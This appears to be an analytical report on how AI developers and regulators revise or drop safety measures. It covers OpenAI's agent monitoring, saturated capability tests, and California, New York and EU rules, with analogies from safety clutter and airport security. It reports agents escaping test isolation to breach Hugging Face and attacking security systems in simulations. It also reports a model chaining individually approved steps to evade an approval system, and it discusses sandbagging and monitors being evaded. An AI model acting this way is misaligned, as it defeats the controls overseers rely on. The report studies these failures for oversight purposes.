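Another problem was that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, such as large training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined the system as it stood up to 21 July, partly to estimate how much of the agents' work it covered. About 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring, according to Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*. For agents using another internal interface, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty.

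OpenAI had also deliberately reduced some safeguards to test the models' full abilities. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the agents' behaviour, had agreed with OpenAI not to assess how effective the safeguards were.

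OpenAI also had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. A team at the company noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Replacing the security tool would not have fixed this problem, because the tool had worked and the failure was in the response to its alert.

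| Safeguard | What went wrong | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation of test environments | Failed: models got past it | Added stronger sandboxes and separate network barriers |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Not applied to every run with tools | Extended it to all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Security alerts | Worked, but staff let the evaluation continue | Told staff to pause work unless they could rule out a real problem |
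| Safeguards used on released products | Reduced for the test | Tested afterwards whether they would have prevented the incident |

The new monitoring has several stages, much like Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI runs detectors on every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. If a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff could let a suspicious run continue without that proof.

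OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models. Anthropic's classifiers added a similar amount in early 2025, before the company introduced probes that need little computing. OpenAI may find it harder to make a similar reduction, since its first stage already uses little computing and its investigators have to follow long chains of actions.

OpenAI also rebuilt the isolation so that one compromised program or service could not by itself give a model unauthorised access to the internet. It removed shared services that models might exploit and cut back standing access rights. In October, it described training environments that work offline in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and said it was using its strongest models to attack the barriers.

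The new arrangements were soon tested. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours, according to a Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Detection had improved since the spring, but the response was still slow. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the response took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

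OpenAI has since relied less on people to stop a run. By November, its system automatically paused work if it detected that a research model had reached the internet. A central control system can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the control system becomes unavailable, the most capable research models stop producing output, as 日本時事新聞 reports, so the loss of the safeguard is hard to overlook.

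OpenAI kept isolation even though it had failed, and surrounded it with other protections. It set out the whole arrangement on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes reports stronger controls at every stage from training to release, and mentions no safeguard that OpenAI withdrew. Keeping isolation is reasonable because a barrier that the strongest model can get past may still stop a weaker one, or delay an escape long enough for monitors to notice. A breach alone therefore gives a developer little reason to retire a barrier.

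OpenAI fundamentally changed its approach after incidents with a model built to work for long periods. The model had learned to get round an approval system that judged each action separately. Each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. More checks of single steps would probably not have solved the problem, because it lay in how the steps combined.

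### Biology tests that models now pass

Developers also have to replace the tests they use to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge are saturated, meaning that its models now pass most of them.

A saturated test may still measure exactly what it always did, but it no longer reliably separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a test 99% of the time and a harmless one only 5% of the time. A fail is then 95 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, so it is strong evidence of safety. If harmless models improve until they pass 95% of the time, a pass becomes almost equally likely from either kind of model and gives the developer almost no information. A fail would still be mildly reassuring, but few models would fail.

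When models saturate OpenAI's automated tests, OpenAI can no longer use those tests to quickly rule out a capability. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that indicates when a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model scores below these levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If it scores above them, OpenAI can turn to slower evidence, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, or treat the threshold as crossed.

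In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that the model did. Once a developer protects all its leading models this way, a quick test of basic knowledge no longer affects whether a model gets the safeguards, so the developer can stop running it with little loss. But Anthropic now depends much more on its classifiers working, because it can no longer argue, as it could when models failed the tests, that even a jailbroken model would be of little use to an attacker.

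Developers still need tests for more advanced abilities. Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists now needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. A test that current models already pass cannot show how far they are from that level. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds.

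Cybersecurity tests are easier to replace. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. It also had experts assess the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Researchers keep finding new software flaws, so testers can keep writing new questions. A working attack also demonstrates the dangerous ability directly, whereas a correct answer about biology shows only some of the knowledge that a weapon would require.

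### How a developer learns that a safeguard has failed

An incident is the hardest evidence to dismiss, but it comes after the damage and shows only failures that somebody notices. When several protections fail together, investigators may also struggle to tell which of them mattered. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. This is encouraging about a repeat of the same incident, but it is weaker evidence about situations that look quite different.

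Red-teaming can expose a weakness before anyone exploits it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic's probe-based classifiers have done well in these tests, while known jailbreaks still sometimes worked against Google DeepMind's. Outside testers also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and the company says it has since patched those that affected production safeguards. What red-teamers find depends on their skill, time and access, and their findings go out of date quickly. When Rein and Kaufman published their findings in October 2026, OpenAI had been changing the system they tested since July. Cross notes that they had not verified the fixes, so the exercise is better evidence that the old monitoring needed work than that the new monitoring is sound.

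Bug bounties bring in a wider range of attackers by paying outsiders to report weaknesses. But someone who wants to use a jailbreak, or can sell it for more elsewhere, has good reason not to report it. If reports stop coming in, the filter may have become stronger, or the reward may have become too small for the effort.

High scores on a capability test can mean that the test no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, but they do not show whether any safeguard works. Low scores can be misleading if a model deliberately does worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding ways to draw out the hidden ability, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

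Users also tell developers when a safeguard gets in their way. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It plans to adjust them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Such complaints are useful but biased towards loosening safeguards, because people notice when a filter wrongly blocks them, while someone who gets dangerous help from a model is unlikely to report it.

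### When a safeguard catches nothing

A safeguard that never catches anything is especially hard to judge. OpenAI says its goal is for future models to behave so well that its misalignment monitors never trigger. If that happens, the models could be safe, but it's also possible that the monitors have stopped working or that the models have learned to avoid them.

Developers can tell some of these possibilities apart by giving the monitor cases it should catch. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. A monitor that misses known incidents needs repair, no matter how few alerts it has raised. Catching them all shows that the monitor can work, although a model might still misbehave in a way nobody thought to simulate.

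A safeguard can also deter human attackers. Some may not try a model they know has strong filters, so the developer has no record of them. Developers can use a planted test to check whether a filter stops an attack, but not to estimate how many people would attack if the filter were removed. A low count of blocked requests does not settle this either, because it could mean that few people want to misuse the model or that most of those who do have gone elsewhere.

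## What do laws and regulators do about outdated measures?

The law now requires developers to explain some changes to their safety measures. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California, New York and the EU all let a developer drop a measure that doesn't work, and none requires proof that it failed.

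### California

SB 53 applies mainly to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, each of these companies must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The company chooses the measures, so it can drop any one of them if it still describes an approach to each subject.

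A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Deleting a whole risk category would presumably be material and correcting a typing error would not, but many real changes fall in between, such as a one-word change from "will" to "may" in a promise about red-teaming. In practice, the developer first decides whether a change is material, and the state would have to dispute that decision afterwards.

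SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification, so a company could meet the requirement by writing that a measure took too much staff time. The company has to publish the framework and the justification on its website, but does not have to send them to any authority. The deadline also seems to let a company end a measure up to a month before telling the public.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Developers can be penalized for failing to publish a required document or to follow their own framework. A company therefore breaks the law if it stops using a measure still promised in its framework, but not if it first deletes the promise and explains why. This gives developers a good reason to keep their frameworks accurate. Unfortunately, it also gives them a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments, which are harder to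 break.

### New York

New York copied California's rules on changing a framework almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to review their frameworks every year and justify material modifications within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's Act differs from California's SB 53 in two ways that could matter. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach. New York also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services with a general power to write rules under the Act. The office could use this power to define what counts as a material modification, and the Act expressly allows it to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks.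 SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's rules are stricter about reviews. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers who sign it must do about systemic risks, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Signatories must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. Such grounds include safeguards that have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective, so a signatory that learns its filter is failing can't wait for the annual review.

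In the assessment, the signatory first considers whether its measures suit the way it builds and releases models now and expects to over the next year. It then lists every case in which it did not follow the framework and explains why. If these cases and explanations suggest that it may fall short again, it must write a plan to correct the problem. Anthropic voluntarily made a similar disclosure of four shortfalls in 2024.

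Signatories must include a changelog with every framework update that describes how and why the framework changed, so they cannot avoid explaining a change by calling it immaterial. They must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore see reasons for removing a measure that are never made public.

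Signatories that discard a measure must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards being circumvented or switched off. They do not have to show that the measure was useless. A developer could therefore meet the requirement after dropping a safeguard that works, if the others are strong enough, or fail it after dropping one that never worked, if the risk had been too high all along. The test is sensible in principle, since people are exposed to the remaining risk whatever the merits of the old safeguard, but it is difficult to apply because nobody can measure that risk precisely.

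The code's security provisions come closest to a rule for replacing measures. A signatory may replace some of the specific protections they list with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, but it must explain to the AI Office how the alternatives do so.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can decline to sign the code and show compliance with the AI Act in another way. The code contains no fines, but under the Act the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

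| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular review | Every year | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner if safeguards weaken |
| Changes that need a reason | "Material modifications", undefined | "Material modifications", undefined | Every update |
| Who receives the reason | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
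| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after approval |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| Proof that a measure failed | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Replacing a filter under each set of rules

Suppose a developer filters requests for help with biological weapons, then replaces the filter with one that catches more attacks and blocks fewer harmless questions.

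In California, the developer's duties depend on how it worded its framework. OpenAI's framework refers only to general tools such as "classifiers, automated detection, human review", so OpenAI could replace one classifier with another without amending it. A developer that had named the old filter would need to amend its framework before switching the filter off, and would then have to decide whether the amendment was material. Even if the amendment was material, the developer would not have to publish a comparison of the two filters. The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, including a summary of the steps it took to follow its framework. The summary might mention the new filter, but a general one could easily omit it.

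The same reasoning will apply in New York from January 2027. The requirement for detail may lead developers to name their filters, and the new office could ask for more information if it writes rules for that.

In the EU, the old filter would already be on record, because signatories give the AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. The report describes all their safeguards, how these withstand attack, and their limitations. Replacing the filter would not necessarily require updating the report. Signatories must update it if something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk, and a better filter strengthens that case. They must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the models' abilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. A developer that had changed only its filter could argue that this exception applied,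 but it would still have to keep a detailed, current description of its safeguards and provide it if the AI Office asked.

Letting developers install a better filter without asking permission makes sense, since attackers would benefit from any delay. The rules differ more if the new filter turns out to be worse. An EU signatory would have to update its report within a reasonable time once it had grounds to think the risk was no longer acceptable. Neither American law specifically requires a company to report that a safeguard has weakened. A company that promised only "classifiers" in its framework would still be keeping its promise with the worse filter.

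### Which document the law covers

Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its legal framework separate from its voluntary one. It uses the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, as going beyond the law. SB 53's rule on material modifications applies only to the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because the law would ensure that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Less than two months after it took effect, the company removed its pause commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic explained the change openly and at length, but SB 53 would have required an explanation only if the company's compliance framework contained the same promise. The law's ban on misleading statements is broader because it covers what a developer tells the public in any document about how it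 manages catastrophic risk, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that kept advertising a filter it had switched off would risk violating the ban.

Legal frameworks can also keep a risk on a developer's list after its voluntary policy drops it, but they have much less influence over how much the developer does about that risk. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed nuclear and radiological risks, along with its references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text. Anthropic's description of its compliance framework includes all of these risks. Manipulation also returned to OpenAI's published policies through a compliance document.

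### Who checks the developer's account

Lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring independent audits but left them out. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a 2025 draft of SB 53 that required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. New York lawmakers dropped audits and whistleblower protections that had appeared in earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Such audits could have caught a measure that lapsed silently, but they would not have tested whether a company was right to end one.

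California protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risk when they report violations to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections matter when a developer retires a safeguard, because often only staff know that it is no longer running.

Incident reports can show regulators that a measure has failed, but California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. A model that escapes its developer's control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, causes catastrophic harm, or deceives the developer in a way that meets several further conditions. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the breach by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote it, calls that a mistake. California therefore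 could not legally require a report on one of the clearest known failures of a safeguard.

The EU code is much better suited to such cases. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning that the model played a role. They must later send an analysis of the causes, including any safeguards that failed or that the model got around. The code also lists near misses among the grounds for reassessing a framework, so a signatory may have to reconsider a measure before any harm has occurred.

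### How governments change their own AI rules

Governments also revise their AI rules, and their reasons deserve the same scrutiny as those of developers. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report to the government on the training of models that used more than 10²⁶ operations, including their security measures and red-teaming results. California later used the same threshold in SB 53. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he issued an order describing existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

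Neither of Trump's orders offered evidence that the reports had failed to reveal dangers. There had also been little time to see whether the reporting requirement worked. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed the rule. The revocation reflected a change in political goals and provides almost no evidence about whether such reporting works.

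New York amended its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, before it had applied to anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. It also defined large developers by revenue, as California does, instead of by computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Matching California makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states. But New York had never imposed the larger fines, so nobody could have known from experience whether they worked.

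For high-risk AI systems, the EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026 mainly changed when duties begin. These systems are used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, or built into regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed their duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first duties had been due to start six days after the amendment took effect. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The missing standards are evidence of poor preparation and may be a good reason to wait, but they are not evidence that the duties would fail to protect people, since the duties had never applied.

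The EU's computing threshold is a better example of planning for a measure to become outdated. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change this figure without a new law as technology develops, although the European Parliament and the member states can block the change.

The threshold can become outdated in two ways. If training becomes twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply to its model. Meanwhile, cheaper computing may bring many fairly ordinary models above the threshold, so that the extra duties fall on developers whose models add little risk. Lowering the threshold would solve the first problem but worsen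 the second, so the Commission can also add other indicators of a model's abilities.

California has a slower procedure for the same problem. By January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can act on the recommendation, which protects developers and the public from sudden changes by officials but leaves an obsolete threshold in force until legislators replace it.

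### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Normally the people who want to remove a rule have to win a vote, and a sunset clause shifts that burden to those who want to keep it. Some medical guidelines carry expiry dates for a similar reason. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a sunset clause.

American surveillance law shows how a sunset clause can help to end an ineffective measure. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress expanded the government's power to collect business records and gave the expanded power an expiry date. The National Security Agency used this power to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress renewed the power several times while the programme was secret. A leak revealed the programme in 2013. In January 2014 a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reported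 that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

The power was due to expire again in June 2015, and Congress used the occasion to end bulk collection and create a narrower programme. The new programme did little better, and the board later found that it had cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The agency had already shut it down in 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020. The 2015 expiry date forced Congress to vote, but earlier expiry dates had passed without any change. In 2015, unlike before, the public knew about the bulk collection and an independent body had tested whether it worked.

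Broader experience with sunset clauses has been rather disappointing. In 1976, American states began passing laws that would close government agencies unless legislators renewed them. Kearney surveyed the results in *Sunset* (1990) and counted 36 states that had adopted such laws and a dozen that had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of time, and legislators renewed most of the agencies they examined.

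Expiry can also remove rules that work. In January 2021 the US health department adopted a plan under which many of its regulations would lapse if officials did not review them on schedule. A useful regulation could have lapsed because staff were too busy to review it. The department withdrew the plan in 2022, before it took effect.

Retrospective review is a gentler alternative. Officials examine a rule after it has been in force for some time, but the rule stays unless they act. *Reexamining Regulations* (US Government Accountability Office, 2007) studied reviews by nine agencies. Reviews required by statute most often led to no change, while those that agencies chose to do more often led to action. Agencies probably choose rules they already suspect need work, so this does not prove that voluntary reviews are better, but it suggests that compulsory ones can easily become a formality. That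 is a concern for the yearly reviews in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

In 2014 the same office looked at 246 reviews that agencies had completed under a programme begun by President Obama. More than 90% led agencies to revise, clarify or eliminate some text, but that figure counts minor rewording as well as the removal of a rule. The savings that agencies estimated came mostly from less paperwork. A rule can involve too much paperwork and still prevent harm, so these results are weak evidence of how many ineffective rules the reviews removed.

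Few reviews can identify an ineffective rule unless someone has already collected the right evidence. California's yearly review will cover whether the definitions in SB 53 still fit the technology, but not whether developers' frameworks reduce risk. New York's office has a wider task. From 2028 it must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and it may recommend changes to the law. But its evidence will come mainly from what developers report, and developers have no duty to test a measure before they drop it.

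## Why do safety measures accumulate?

AI developers do cut back or replace measures in their safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI recorded eighteen such changes in under two years. Safety rules on building sites, at airports and in office computing are much closer to append-only lists, to which people add measures but never remove any. Researchers have studied why rules accumulate in those fields, and most of the reasons would also apply to AI rules once legislators write them into law.

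### Safety clutter

Drew Rae and colleagues, safety researchers in Australia, coined the term "safety clutter" in 2018. It means the procedures, documents, roles and activities that an organisation carries out in the name of safety but that do not make its operational work safer, as Lingard explains in *What is safety clutter, really?*

Rae's group described three ways clutter builds up. The first is duplication, as when a contractor and its client each make a worker fill in a form about the same hazard. The second is generalisation, where managers write a rule for one dangerous job and apply it to jobs where the danger hardly exists. The third is over-specification, where managers prescribe far more detail than the hazard calls for.

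Safety measures accumulate because organisations add them more readily than they remove them. Every accident or audit gives people a reason to add a measure, while few events prompt anyone to remove one. Adding a measure also requires less proof than removing one. Shire, a researcher quoted on the website myosh, says that nobody demanded evidence before adding an activity in any of the organisations that one group of researchers studied. Shire also warns that attempts to simplify can backfire, presumably because a single broad rule covers tasks that none of the narrow rules did.

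The evidence that clutter does harm is weaker than the evidence that it exists. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that serious injuries and deaths in North American construction have stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety management, and that researchers partly blame clutter. The plateau suggests that the extra effort has achieved little, but it could have other causes, and it does not show which measures are useless. Lingard found that construction firms are reluctant to remove anything even though they worry that their systems are bloated.

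### Blame, invisible benefits and owners

Suppose an official is 95% sure that a checkpoint rule does nothing. If she ends it and no attack follows, travellers save a few minutes and few of them learn that she was responsible. If an attack does follow, investigators will ask who ended the rule, perhaps even if it could not have stopped that attack. Since no one is likely to question her for keeping the rule, she can protect herself by doing so, even if she believes the public would be better off without it.

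Keeping a rule may impose a large total burden and still produce few complaints. If two million passengers a day each spend 30 seconds on a checkpoint rule, together they lose almost 17,000 hours a day, but no passenger loses enough to campaign against it. The agency that imposes the rule doesn't bear that burden either. AI developers pay for their own tests and safeguards, which may be one reason they retire measures more readily than governments do.

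The benefit of a measure against rare events is also hard to see. Many American maternity wards put electronic tags on babies to prevent abductions. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) puts the risk at about one in 375,000 births. A hospital with 4,000 births a year would expect one abduction every 94 years without any tags, so it can learn almost nothing about whether tags work from its own record. The national record is not much more helpful. There were about eleven abductions a year over 22 years, and the rate fell steeply in that time, mostly because of education programmes at hospitals. Anyone crediting the tags would have to separate their effect from that of the programmes.

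Measures also become hard to remove once people's jobs depend on them. The people hired to run a check, train others in it and audit the results usually sincerely believe in its value, too. Hal Arkes, who studies decision-making at Ohio State University, makes a related point about budgets in Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*. Leaders who add staff and money make friends, he says, whereas "subtraction has serious downsides".

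Ownership is also useful, because a measure that nobody owns tends to lapse. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, believes that the company's models resist jailbreaks better because the old policy made this a public goal. Many teams had to cooperate to integrate the safety classifiers, keep them inexpensive to run and decide which customers to exempt, and most had other priorities. The policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer the standing to coordinate these teams.

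### Do people overlook subtraction?

Some measures may survive because nobody thinks of removing them. Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and colleagues tested this idea in experiments they published in *Nature* in 2021. They first gave 1,585 people eight puzzles and problems, each solvable by adding or removing something. In one, participants had to make a pattern of coloured squares symmetrical. Of the 94 who completed it, 73 added squares, 18 removed squares and three rearranged the existing ones.

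In another experiment, a single block in one corner held up the flat roof of a Lego structure. The researchers asked 197 passers-by to stabilise the roof so that it would not crush a figure underneath. Participants earned a dollar for a solution but paid 10 cents for each piece they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the corner block and let the roof rest on the wide pillar below. Only 40 of the 98 people who were told just the price of adding pieces did this, compared with 60 of the 99 who were also told that removing pieces was free.

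The reminder raised the share of participants who removed the block from 41% to 61%, though it told them little that they couldn't have worked out themselves. Adams and colleagues concluded that many people had left the block in place because they had never considered removing it. Participants removed less when the researchers distracted them with other information, and more after three practice runs. The team also found the pattern outside the laboratory. Meyvis and Yoon report in *Adding is Favoured over Subtracting in Problem Solving* that when a new university president asked for ideas for improvement, only 11% of the replies involved ending an existing rule, practice or programme.

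In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) challenged the design of these experiments. They pointed out that the instructions always mentioned adding before subtracting, and that about 63% of the grids' squares started empty, which made the coloured squares look like something to build on. They also suspected that the Lego figure drew people's eyes to the front of the tower, away from the block they could remove.

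*People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) repeated two of the tasks with 55 adults in Sweden and the United States. Changing the order of the instructions made no difference. With neutral patterns, the adults were as likely to remove squares as to add them. In the Lego task, fewer people only removed pieces than added pieces or did both, and most of those who only removed pieces were Swedish. The sample was small, but the habit of overlooking removal evidently depends on the task and the person.

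The largest recent test supports the original finding. In *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) gave similar tasks to more than 1,300 people and to two of OpenAI's older language models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both people and models favoured adding, the models more strongly. When removal was the more efficient solution, people added less often, but GPT-4 added more often. A language model asked to improve a safety policy might therefore make it longer, although current models may behave differently.

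Nobody in these experiments risked blame, so a tendency to overlook removal would be a separate obstacle from the official's fear of being blamed for it. A reviewer who has not thought of removing a measure only needs to be asked about it, but one who fears blame needs some protection. An annual review that asks only whether a framework is still adequate neither raises the question of removal nor protects the reviewer.

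### When reassurance is worth having

Frightened people want to see something done, and a visible measure satisfies them whether or not it works. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier uses the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. His example is the photo ID check in an office building's lobby, which doesn't stop terrorists because they have IDs too.

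Schneier coined the term "security theater" in 2003 and generally used it as a criticism. Four years later he conceded that it can be worthwhile when people feel less safe than they are. He thought the tags hospitals put on babies were mainly a cheap way to calm parents while staff took a child away for tests. He made the same case for tamper-resistant seals on medicines, which a poisoner can get around with a syringe, and for the National Guard troops who stood in airports with unloaded guns after September 2001. In each case people overestimated a small danger, so a measure that only reduced their fear made their sense of the risk more accurate.

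The airport example is stronger than it looks, because fear of flying can cause deaths. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that roughly 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because they drove instead of flying. If unarmed soldiers persuaded some people to fly rather than drive, they saved lives. But visible security can also discourage flying. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon found that the baggage screening introduced at the end of 2002 cut passenger numbers by about 6%, apparently because it made flying less convenient.

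Schneier's argument therefore holds only if people overestimate the danger and the measure costs little. He adds that most security theater fails this test, and that politicians and companies usually use theater to avoid the hard work of making people safer. An AI developer probably could not pass the test either, because nobody knows how large the severe risks from AI are, so the developer cannot show that the public overestimates them. Directors and regulators also read these frameworks when they decide how much protection to demand, and a measure that reassures them without working could lead them to demand too little.

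### Shoes at the airport

Critics of security theater have often cited the American rule that passengers must take off their shoes at airport security. On 22 December 2001, Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made shoe removal compulsory in 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). The rule let screeners X-ray shoes for explosives, which metal detectors cannot find.

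Since 2013, the government has let members of its PreCheck programme keep their shoes on in return for a background check and a fee, now about $78 for five years, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). This exception made the rule look less essential, although it does not imply that the rule is useless for people the government has not vetted.

In 2015, undercover investigators testing airport checkpoints got fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. They still succeeded about 80% of the time two years later, according to International Airport Review, which also relied on ABC's sources. Passengers were taking off their shoes throughout this period, so the shoe rule did not make checkpoints reliable. But the tests did not measure how many shoe bombs would have got through without it.

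On 8 July 2025, Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule that airline passengers take off their shoes at security. The rule had lasted nineteen years, and PreCheck members had been exempt for the last twelve. Noem credited new technology and several layers of screening. TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025) also promised more hospitality and shorter waits. So the government's reasons were that the rule had become obsolete and that it took too much time. The government published no test of whether the remaining layers would catch a bomb in a shoe.

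On 26 August, seven weeks after the change, the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, sent Noem an urgent warning based on undercover tests. Senator Tammy Duckworth's office wrote in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy* that some body scanners reportedly "can't scan shoes". If so, the new policy had opened a security gap that the old one had covered.

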